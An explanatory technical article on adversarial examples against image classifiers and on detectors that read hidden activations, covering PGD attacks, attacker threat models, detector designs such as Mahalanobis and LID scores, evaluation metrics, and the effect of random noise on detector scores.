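# Evading Adversarial-Input Detectors That Read Hidden Activations: Noise, Adaptive Attacks and Defences

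## Adversarial examples, hidden activations and what an attacker can reach

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, the attacker changes the colours of a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original "truck" labels the altered copy "frog". Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-authors demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since found adversarial examples in nearly every domain where people use these networks.

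A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of intermediate numerical results called hidden activations (also intermediate features or latent representations). Some defences use a latent-space detector, a rule or small model that flags inputs whose activations look unusual. How well a detector works depends on what the attacker knows about it and what the attacker can change, so a detector that works well against one kind of attacker often works less well against another.

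### A network as a chain of layers

A classifier network is a chain of simple functions. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the layer before it produced, mixes them, and passes a new list on. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, layer $i$ computes

$$F^{i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(A^{i} \cdot F^{i-1}(x) + b^{i}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, and $F^{0}(x)$ is $x$. The matrix $A^i$ and the vector $b^i$ are parameters fixed by training. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without a non-linear step like this, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

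The hidden activations are the values a network computes between the pixels and the logits, and even small models have many of them. In *RAID*, Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) used a 12-layer network with 2,208 neurons to sort small colour images into ten categories, so a detector for that network can use roughly 2,200 numbers per image.

Eniser and colleagues argue that an attack must leave a trace in the hidden activations. An adversarial image changes the network's prediction, so the numbers in the output layer must differ from those for the original image. The output layer computes its numbers from the layer before, so those must differ too, and so on back through the network. This is right, but it compares the altered truck with the original truck, and a detector doesn't have the original. It has to detect that the activations differ from those of ordinary images in general, including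 real photographs of frogs. If an attacker can find an altered truck whose activations match those of a real frog, a detector that reads only activations can't tell the two apart.

### How an attacker builds one

Let $C(x)$ be the label that the network gives to image $x$, and suppose that this label is correct. An altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if it is close to $x$ and $C(x') \neq C(x)$. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses in advance which wrong label the network should give. Researchers mostly measure closeness by either $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value, or $L_2$, the Euclidean distance between the two images.

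Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the attack that appears most often in work on detectors. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their study around it. It repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $y$ is the correct label. $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, which the attacker leaves alone. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ records, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The function sgn keeps only the direction, up or down, and the attacker moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker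 may make. If a step carries the image outside that set, the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves it back to the nearest allowed image. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. During training they ran PGD for seven steps of size 2. A pixel with the value 120, for example, has to stay between 112 and 128. Starting from 120, four upward steps bring it to 128. A fifth would make it 130, so the projection puts it back to 128.

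They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and for each image nearly every run ended at a very similar loss. From this they conjectured that no attack based on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD.

$L$ in the formula does not have to be the classifier's loss. An attacker who knows about a detector can add its score to $L$, and the same loop then searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

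### Why defenders turned to detection

The obvious remedy is a classifier that labels altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which runs PGD against the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy when trained only on ordinary images. After adversarial training, it correctly labelled 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack. This was a large advance at the time, but the network still mislabelled more than half of the attacked images.

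Carlini and Wagner gave this difficulty as the reason researchers had begun to build detectors instead, and Eniser and colleagues gave the same reason three years later. Rejecting a suspicious image seems easier than working out what it really shows. A detector can also be added to a classifier already in use without retraining it.

Robust classifiers have improved a good deal since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Under the same limit of 8 per pixel value, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. Some of the remaining errors under attack may be impossible to fix. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network with 73.71% accuracy under attack, and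 human viewers also failed on many of the images it got wrong. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, which affects an operator even when nobody attacks. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models in this group, Bunzel puts the average drop at 7.59 percentage points, compared with the same or a closely related architecture with ordinary training.

So a detector that barely reduces clean accuracy would be useful. But Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is, in one sense, no easier than robust classification. Suppose a detector is robust up to distance $\epsilon$, meaning that the system accepts the clean image $x$ with the right label and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either raises an alarm or still gives the right label. One can then use it to build a classifier that never refuses and is robust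 up to $\epsilon/2$.

The construction takes an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker has moved by at most $\epsilon/2$ from a clean image $x$, and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the construction outputs its label. If the detector raises an alarm, the construction searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. Such an image must exist, because $x$ is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ away from $x$, where by assumption the detector accepts nothing with a wrong label, so the output is correct.

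Nobody could run this classifier, because the search is intractable for a deep network, but it is useful for checking published claims. It needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. An impressive detector result therefore implies an equally impressive classifier, and should surprise readers just as much. For 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than the best anyone had built. This does not prove that all 12 claims were false, but others had already broken many of these detectors.

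### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can change

A claim that a detector works is always relative to some attacker. The weakest in the literature is the oblivious attacker (also called "static" or "zero-knowledge"), who fools the classifier without taking any detector into account. Detectors often do very well against this attacker, but that is little evidence of security. Athalye and Carlini write in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", because a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be there. Carlini had helped to define the oblivious attacker in 2017 to show that some defences fail even against so weak an opponent. One of the two defences in the later paper, a network that cleans up images before classification, was claimed to be secure against this attacker. Running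 PGD through the cleaning network and the classifier together reduced its accuracy to 0%.

An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to fool it too. In the white-box version, which researchers treat as the proper test, the attacker has the architecture and parameters of both the classifier and the detector. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the opponent knows how the system works, since designs leak. The defender may keep a small secret that is easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker with partial knowledge, who knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it but lacks its parameters. This attacker trains a substitute detector and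 attacks that instead, since adversarial examples made for one model often work on another.

Papers on this subject often grant the attacker "access to internal layers", which nearly always means read-only access. The attacker runs a copy of the network, reads the activations, and computes gradients back through the layers to the pixels, then changes the pixels and submits the image as an ordinary input. The threat model in *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) is typical in that the attacker can observe gradients, activations and weights but change only the input.

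An attacker with write access can change the activations while the model runs. An attacker with read access who submits $x+\delta$ produces the activations $F^i(x+\delta)$ at layer $i$, and $\delta$ must come from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. With write access, the attacker can replace $F^i(x)$ with $F^i(x)+\eta$ for any chosen $\eta$, and the later layers compute from the result. The new activations may be ones that no image would produce. Write access is therefore strictly more powerful at that layer, and a detector that fails against it may still work against an attacker who can only submit images.

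The ability to change activations directly is also an unusual one for an attacker to have. Activations normally exist for a fraction of a second in the memory of the machine that runs the model. Someone who can change them there can probably also change the detector's verdict or skip the detector, and so doesn't need a carefully designed perturbation. Carlini and colleagues exclude attackers who flip bits in a network's weights or cause errors in its data pipeline for much the same reason, since no defence against adversarial examples could stop them. Altered activations are a realistic worry mainly when one party sends activations to another. In split inference, for example, one machine runs the early layers and sends the activations to a second machine that runs the rest, so the sender can tamper with them while the receiver keeps control of the detector.

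### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each input a suspicion score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system rejects the input. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, a detector flags 50 of 1,000 clean images and 800 of 1,000 adversarial images. Its false-positive rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, and its true-positive rate, also called the detection rate, is 800/1,000, or 80%.

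The detector missed 200 of the 1,000 adversarial images, but some of those 200 may not fool the classifier. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 images fool the classifier and that the detector missed 180 of those. The bypass rate, which is the share of inputs that both fool the classifier and pass the detector, is then 18% of all attempts. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) divides by successful attacks only, which gives 180/900, or 20%. The difference is small here but can be large when the attack is weak: if only 100 of the 1,000 images fooled the classifier, the bypass rate over all attempts could not exceed 10%, however poor the detector was.

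All of these numbers depend on the threshold. To avoid choosing one, many papers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. If each of the 1,000 adversarial images is paired with each of the 1,000 clean ones, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the adversarial image has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC sometimes falls below 0.5, when an adaptive attacker has pushed the adversarial images' scores below those of clean images.

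The AUC can mislead because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. Suppose a test has 1,000 clean images and 1,000 adversarial ones. 100 of the clean images are blurred, badly lit or otherwise strange, and score higher than every adversarial image, while the other 900 score lower than every adversarial image. The adversarial image scores higher in 900,000 of the million pairs, so the AUC is 0.90, which looks good. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector may flag only 10 clean images, so its threshold must fall within the scores of the 100 strange images, above every adversarial image. It therefore detects no adversarial images at that rate, though it would detect all of them at a false-positive rate of 10%.

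Real detectors are rarely this extreme, but some come close. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second network to check a classifier's predictions and attacked the pair adaptively. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.79 and the detection rate at 1% false positives was 21.5%. Against an $L_2$ attack on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.72, but the detection rate at the same false positive rate was just 1.6%.

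A low false-positive rate matters because attacks are usually rare. If a service receives a million clean images and 100 adversarial ones a day, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will reject 10,000 clean images to catch at most 100 adversarial ones. At 5%, it will reject 50,000. Carlini and Wagner found a much higher rate when they tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10 against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. The detectors had to reject 40% of the clean images to catch 70% of the adversarial ones.

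## How detectors use hidden activations

To build a latent-space detector, the defender runs clean images through the classifier, records the activations at one or more layers, and uses them to derive a rule that gives any new image a suspicion score based on its activations. Detectors differ in which layers they read, which score they compute, and whether the defender needs adversarial examples to fit the rule. The last difference matters because defenders don't have examples of future attacks.

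The best-known designs date from 2017 and 2018. Researchers tested them on small images, mostly against oblivious attackers, who ignore the detector, and adaptive attackers later defeated several of them. The published results still show how well each score separates clean images from oblivious attacks.

Four attacks recur in these tests. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same as PGD. DeepFool estimates where the nearest class boundary lies and takes the shortest step across it. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and lets the user set how confident the network must be in that label.

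### The assumption that attacks leave the clean region

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost all combinations of them look like meaningless static. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) explain the usual assumption that meaningful inputs lie on manifolds, surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. Moving along the surface for one class might rotate or shift the object in the picture.

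*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) bases its detector on the assumption that an attack must push an image off the surface of real photographs, because it changes the label without changing what the image shows. An altered truck that the network classifies as a frog could end up far from the surface of real frog photographs. It could also end up close to that surface, either near the boundary between trucks and frogs or well past it, and would then be harder to detect.

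They also observed this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As BIM ran, the density of clean training images around the altered digit fell for the correct class and rose for the wrong one. The two curves usually crossed near the step where the network's prediction changed.

Attacks will probably leave the surface that clean photographs lie on, because most of the directions open to an attacker lead off it. Photographs might vary in only 30 directions, for example, while the attacker can move in 3,072. But the attacker's loss rewards only a wrong label, so leaving the surface is a side effect that an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid.

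Detectors look for this departure in the activations because it is often easier to measure there. Feinman and colleagues expected deeper layers to flatten the curved surfaces of pixel space. Zheng and Hong (2018), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties of Deep Neural Networks*, add that hidden layers often have fewer dimensions than the image and that the network can amplify a small perturbation. For example, suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by about 0.96, although each pixel contributes only about 0.0003.

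### A small network trained to recognise attacks

The most direct design trains a second classifier to detect adversarial inputs from the first one's hidden activations. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small convolutional network to an intermediate layer of an existing classifier. They made an adversarial copy of every training image, froze the classifier's parameters, and trained the small network to label originals 0 and adversarial copies 1. The small network outputs an estimated probability that the input is adversarial. The natural threshold is 0.5, which an operator can raise to reduce false alarms.

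The CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer network with 91.3% accuracy on clean images. The detector was tested on equal numbers of clean and altered images. It classified more than 80% of them correctly when oblivious attacks cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% when they cut it below 10%. A detector with 90% accuracy could still wrongly flag a tenth of the clean images.

On larger photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, the detector was at least 85% accurate against every attack except a weak iterative one measured in $L_2$, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack recognised the weak version with 78% accuracy, so the weak attack did leave detectable traces, which the detector trained directly on it had missed.

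A detector may learn features specific to the attack it was trained on rather than features common to all attacks. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on a strong iterative attack also detected FGSM, but the reverse did not hold. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones.

Zheng and Hong reproduce a harsher test from the paper that introduced SafetyNet, another detector. In that test, Metzen's design scored 98.2% on the iterative attack used in training, but 49.3%, about chance, on both DeepFool and a weaker version of the training attack. The result on the weaker attack agrees with what Metzen and colleagues had found, but the DeepFool result conflicts with their report that detectors trained on iterative attacks carried over to DeepFool relatively well. They also showed that an attacker with access to the detector's gradients could reduce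 its performance to close to chance.

### Density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues computed two numbers for each image. One is a kernel density, which measures how closely clean training images surround the new image in the last hidden layer. If the network labels image $x$ as class $t$, the density is

$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_j \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_j)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

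Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, and $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$. Each training image adds nearly 1 if its activations are close to those of $x$ and nearly 0 if they are far. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. If it is too small, the density has gaps between training images, and if it is too large, everything looks normal. For the altered truck image, the sum runs over the training images of frogs, because the network labelled it "frog".

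The density can miss an image that ends up close to the frog surface, so the second number measures uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. Feinman and colleagues left it on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times, and measured how much the outputs varied. They expected the outputs to vary more where the network was unsure.

A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, combined the two numbers. Its weights were fitted using adversarial examples from every attack in the study. Across all attacks, the AUC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on SVHN and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. The lowest AUC for a single attack was 0.72, for FGSM on CIFAR-10. The detector also had to accept images with ordinary random noise added, which made the test harder than using only clean images.

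Density and uncertainty sometimes give conflicting results. One version of BIM keeps altering an image long after the network has changed its answer, which moves the image well past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, 98.8% of the resulting images had a lower density than their originals, but only 4% had a higher uncertainty, because the network gave the wrong answer more consistently than it had given the right one.

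A detector that had learned to flag high uncertainty would rank such images the wrong way round. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) trained an uncertainty detector on a one-step attack and tested it on this version of BIM. Its AUC was 0.03, meaning it almost always scored an adversarial image as less suspicious than an image it was supposed to accept.

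### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats every direction in activation space alike. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and two neurons may nearly always rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, defined the score at layer $i$ as

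$$M_i(x) = \max_c \; -\left(F^i(x)-\hat{\mu}_{i,c}\right)^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}_i^{-1}\left(F^i(x)-\hat{\mu}_{i,c}\right)$$

The vector $\hat{\mu}_{i,c}$ is the average activation of the training images in class $c$. The covariance matrix $\hat{\Sigma}_i$ describes how much the activations vary around their class averages and which ones vary together. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class average, and taking the maximum picks the nearest class. A normal image scores close to zero, and an unusual one has a large negative score.

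Take a layer with only two neurons. Clean frogs average $(10, 10)$, clean trucks average $(0, 0)$, and the covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\hat{\Sigma} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large off-diagonal 4s mean that the two neurons usually move together. A real frog produces $(13, 13)$, which differs from the frog average by $(3, 3)$, so its squared distance is $(5 \cdot 9 - 8 \cdot 9 + 5 \cdot 9)/9 = 2$. An altered truck produces $(13, 7)$, which differs by $(3, -3)$, so its squared distance is $(5 \cdot 9 + 8 \cdot 9 + 5 \cdot 9)/9 = 18$. Both images are further from the truck average, with squared distances of about 38 and 40, so their scores are −2 and −18.

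The two images are equally far from the frog average in Euclidean distance. Neither neuron has an unusual value in either image, since each is 3 away from its average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The altered truck stands out only because one neuron is above its average and the other is below.

If clean activations follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution exactly, a share $e^{-d/2}$ of them has a squared distance above $d$. A threshold of 6 would then flag about 5% of clean frogs, as well as the altered truck. Real activations are only roughly Gaussian, so a defender sets the threshold from the scores of clean images.

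All classes in the formula share one covariance matrix because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, a single class usually has too few images for a reliable estimate. A matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 provides only 5,000 training images per class. Even the shared matrix often has no inverse, because some features are exact combinations of others. The standard remedy, described in *Igeood* (2022), is to use the pseudo-inverse instead. Lee and colleagues also reduced the number of features by averaging each channel of a convolutional layer over the whole image.

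Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model by showing that if the activations of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as the output of a softmax classifier. This doesn't prove that a trained network has Gaussian activations, and they claim only that it might. As evidence, they showed that assigning images to the class with the nearest average activation, measured by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. However, this tests the model on the bulk of each class, but detection depends more on the rare images at its edges.

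The full detector first shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which Lee and colleagues found can better separate clean images from abnormal ones. It then computes the score at several layers and adds the scores, weighted by a logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network, its AUC was above 0.99 against FGSM and BIM, 0.96 against Carlini–Wagner and 0.92 against DeepFool.

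The paper is less clear about how many attacks the detector would catch at a fixed false-positive rate. Its introduction gives 95.8% as the detection rate for Carlini–Wagner attacks when the detector accepts 95% of clean images, but its results section gives the same figure as the AUC.

### Nearest neighbours and local dimension

A defender can also compare a new image with individual training images. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel find the $k$ training images with the most similar activations at every layer and check whether their labels match the network's prediction. They reasoned that if a truck image is altered so that the network classifies it as a frog, its neighbours will be trucks in the early layers and frogs in the last, so the neighbours' labels must contradict the prediction at some layer before the last.

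For each candidate label, the method counts the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. It then compares this count with the counts for a calibration set of clean, labelled images kept out of training. Suppose the network has five layers and the method finds ten neighbours at each. The network classifies an altered image of a truck as a frog, and 30 of the 50 neighbours are not labelled "frog". If 20 of 1,000 calibration images have 30 or more neighbours whose labels differ from the image's true label, the label "frog" gets a value of 0.02. The highest such value over all labels is the image's credibility.

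A detector that rejects every image with a credibility below 0.05 will reject at most about 5% of clean images, as long as they resemble the calibration images. There is no guarantee of how many adversarial images it will reject.

Ma and colleagues used the distances to the neighbours and ignored their labels. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around a point. In a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points, while in a ten-dimensional space, doubling the radius of a ball takes in about a thousand times as many. The estimate is

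$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_j(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

where $r_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If they are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.5. The second point has a hollow around it and then several neighbours at nearly the same distance, as is typical in many dimensions.

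Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than normal images. An attack can use every available direction, and the altered image's neighbours probably come from several classes' surfaces. In their two-dimensional example, a normal and an adversarial point had the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but their LID estimates were 1.53 and 4.36 respectively.

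The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector estimates LID at each layer using a random batch of 100 clean images, then feeds the estimates to a logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images. Its AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.99 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN. Its AUC against FGSM on CIFAR-10 was lower, at 0.82.

Even attackers unaware of the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector can get past it. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reports that LID fails on high-confidence adversarial examples made for a different network, including when the defender trains the detector on the same attack at the same confidence setting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes adversarial images that the detector accepted 97% of the time, compared with 98% for unaltered images. Ma and colleagues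 had presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a complete defence.

### Models of normal activations alone

Apart from nearest-neighbour credibility, the detectors above use adversarial examples somewhere in their training, if only to weight the layers. Zheng and Hong used none. Their detector, I-defender, fits a Gaussian mixture to the activations of each class in the network's fully connected layers:

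$$p(H(x) \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}\left(H(x) \mid \mu_{ck}, \Sigma_{ck}\right)$$

$H(x)$ is the list of activations, and the mixture for class $c$ is a sum of $K$ Gaussian distributions with weights $w_k$. A mixture can describe a class that has several clusters, such as green frogs on leaves and brown frogs on soil, where a single average would fall between them. The detector rejects an image that the network labels "frog" if the frog mixture gives its activations a probability density below the frog threshold. Zheng and Hong chose each threshold so that 95% or 99% of clean training images would pass.

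On MNIST, I-defender had an AUC of 0.99 against large FGSM perturbations made with a substitute network, and 0.96 against perturbations a third of that size. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the AUCs were 0.985 and 0.93.

For CIFAR-10, the paper reports a "semi white-box" attack, Zheng and Hong's name for an oblivious attack. The label is worth checking in any detector paper, because some authors even call an attacker "white-box" who has only the classifier's gradients.

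With the 95% threshold, I-defender scored 81.3% on the strong iterative attack, compared with 98.2% for Metzen's design, which had been trained on that attack. On DeepFool, which Metzen's design had not been trained on, I-defender scored 87.6% and Metzen's design scored 49.3%.

Zheng and Hong call these CIFAR-10 scores AUCs, but the scores change with the threshold, and an AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. They are probably the average of the share of clean images accepted and the share of adversarial images rejected. If so, the 95% threshold rejected more than the intended 5% of clean test images. Loosening the threshold from 95% to 99% raised the DeepFool score by 3.1 points. A looser threshold can't catch more attacks, so the share of clean test images accepted must have risen by at least 6.1 points, compared with 4 points on the training images. A defender who sets thresholds on training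 images will therefore underestimate the false-positive rate. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* avoids this problem by using a separate calibration set.

Gaussian mixtures need many parameters for wide layers, since each full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons. I-defender avoids this problem by ignoring the convolutional layers. A defender could instead fit the mixture to the scores of several other detectors, or to a few neurons that react strongly to a simple attack, although selecting neurons this way makes the detector depend on known attacks again.

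### Which layer to read

Early layers respond to edges and textures, and an attack's small perturbation changes their activations only slightly, so a detector that reads these layers can miss it. By the last layers, the perturbation has grown enough to change the label, but the activations may now resemble those of the wrong class. A detector that reads these layers can therefore mistake an altered image of a truck for an ordinary image of a frog.

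Experiments disagree about where the best point lies:

- Metzen and colleagues got the best results against FGSM and iterative attacks from a middle layer, and against DeepFool from a later one.
- For Ma and colleagues, LID scores on CIFAR-10 were of little use in the convolutional layers, became informative in the fully connected layers, and separated the images best at the softmax output.
- Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often worked better than the last hidden layer, including against DeepFool.

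These groups used different networks and computed different scores, which helps explain why they disagree. Attacks that barely change the local dimension in a layer may still produce an unusual combination of activations there.

If a detector reads many layers, its designer doesn't have to pick one. Lee and colleagues measured the benefit on a related task, detecting photographs of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 network, which has no class for them. At a 5% false-positive rate, the Mahalanobis score from the last hidden layer caught 54.5% of the photographs. Combining layers raised this to 91.5%, without the extra step of adjusting the image first.

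However, the combination needs weights, and these depend on the attacks used to fit them. When Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on FGSM alone, the AUC against DeepFool, which stops just across the decision boundary, fell from 0.92 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.72 on SVHN. Against BIM, which works in much the same way as FGSM, it fell by less than 0.02 on both datasets.

### The same scores on other networks

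Several of these groups tested one another's detectors, and the results varied widely even though none of the attacks were designed to evade the detectors. The table gives AUCs against versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

| Score | Tested by | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout uncertainty | Feinman and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional | 0.92 |
| Density and dropout uncertainty | Ma and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional | 0.94 |
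| Density and softmax confidence | Lee and colleagues | 34-layer ResNet | 0.56 |
| LID | Ma and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional | 0.99 |
| LID | Lee and colleagues | 34-layer ResNet | 0.82 |
| LID | Lee and colleagues | 100-layer DenseNet | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis | Lee and colleagues | 34-layer ResNet | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis | Lee and colleagues | 100-layer DenseNet | 0.87 |

The density score dropped partly because Lee and colleagues replaced dropout uncertainty with the classifier's top softmax probability. The attack settings also differed, since Feinman and colleagues used a version that changes few pixels. Neither difference explains why the Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell by 0.09 between two networks in the same paper. A defender therefore can't use a published AUC as an estimate for a different classifier, and has to measure the detector again on the network it will protect.

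## What random noise does to a detector's score

The activations that a detector reads may contain random noise, for instance from a camera sensor, an unreliable connection, or someone who adds it on purpose. An attacker can add noise without knowing how the detector works, but noise changes the score far less efficiently than an optimised perturbation does. It also makes inputs score as more suspicious on a detector that measures distance from normal activations.

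In the derivations below, the noise $\eta$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, added to the $d$ activations of one layer.

### A linear score

The simplest detector computes a weighted sum of the activations, $s(a) = w \cdot a + b$, and flags the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. Adding noise $\eta$ to the activations changes this score by $w \cdot \eta$, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. The change is small because most of the contributions from the $d$ activations cancel.

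The noise $\eta$ has length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but it typically changes the score by only about $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. An attacker who could choose a perturbation of the same length would point it along $-w$, lowering the score by $\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\lVert w\rVert$. This is $\sqrt{d}$ times the typical effect of noise, or about 23 times when $d = 512$.

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\lVert w\rVert = 1$, the noise has a length of about 4.5 but typically shifts the score by only 0.2, up as often as down. If an attack scores 1 above the threshold, random noise will bring its score below the threshold about once in 3.5 million tries. An optimised perturbation needs a length of just over 1 to do this every time.

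The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) worked out the general case in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. If the noise has covariance matrix $C$, it typically shifts a linear score by $\sqrt{w^{\top} C w}$. If half of the noise's total variance lay along $w$, the typical shift would be 71% of the optimised one, although its sign would still be random. Noise added to pixels can become uneven by the time it reaches a hidden layer, because the network amplifies some directions more than others.

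### The same gap in classifiers

Most of the theory concerns classifiers, but a detector is itself a classifier with two classes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest perturbation that changes a label, $r^*$, with the shortest one that lies inside a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions, $r^*_{\mathcal{S}}$. They proved that for a linear classifier, with high probability,

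$$\lVert r^*_{\mathcal{S}}\rVert \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\lVert r^*\rVert$$

With $m = 1$, the attacker can choose only how far to move along one random direction, and the factor is $\sqrt{d}$, as above. The approximation is rough for $m = 1$ and becomes accurate as $m$ grows. The formula also covers attackers who can optimise only a little. With 512 activations, an attacker who can combine five random directions needs a perturbation about 10 times the shortest possible one, compared with 23 times for a single direction.

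The result extends to deep networks if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the image. To check this, Fawzi and colleagues measured the ratio of the two lengths on 1,000 images for each of four networks and divided it by $\sqrt{d/m}$, so a perfect prediction would give 1. For subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions, the averages were between 1.04 and 1.10.

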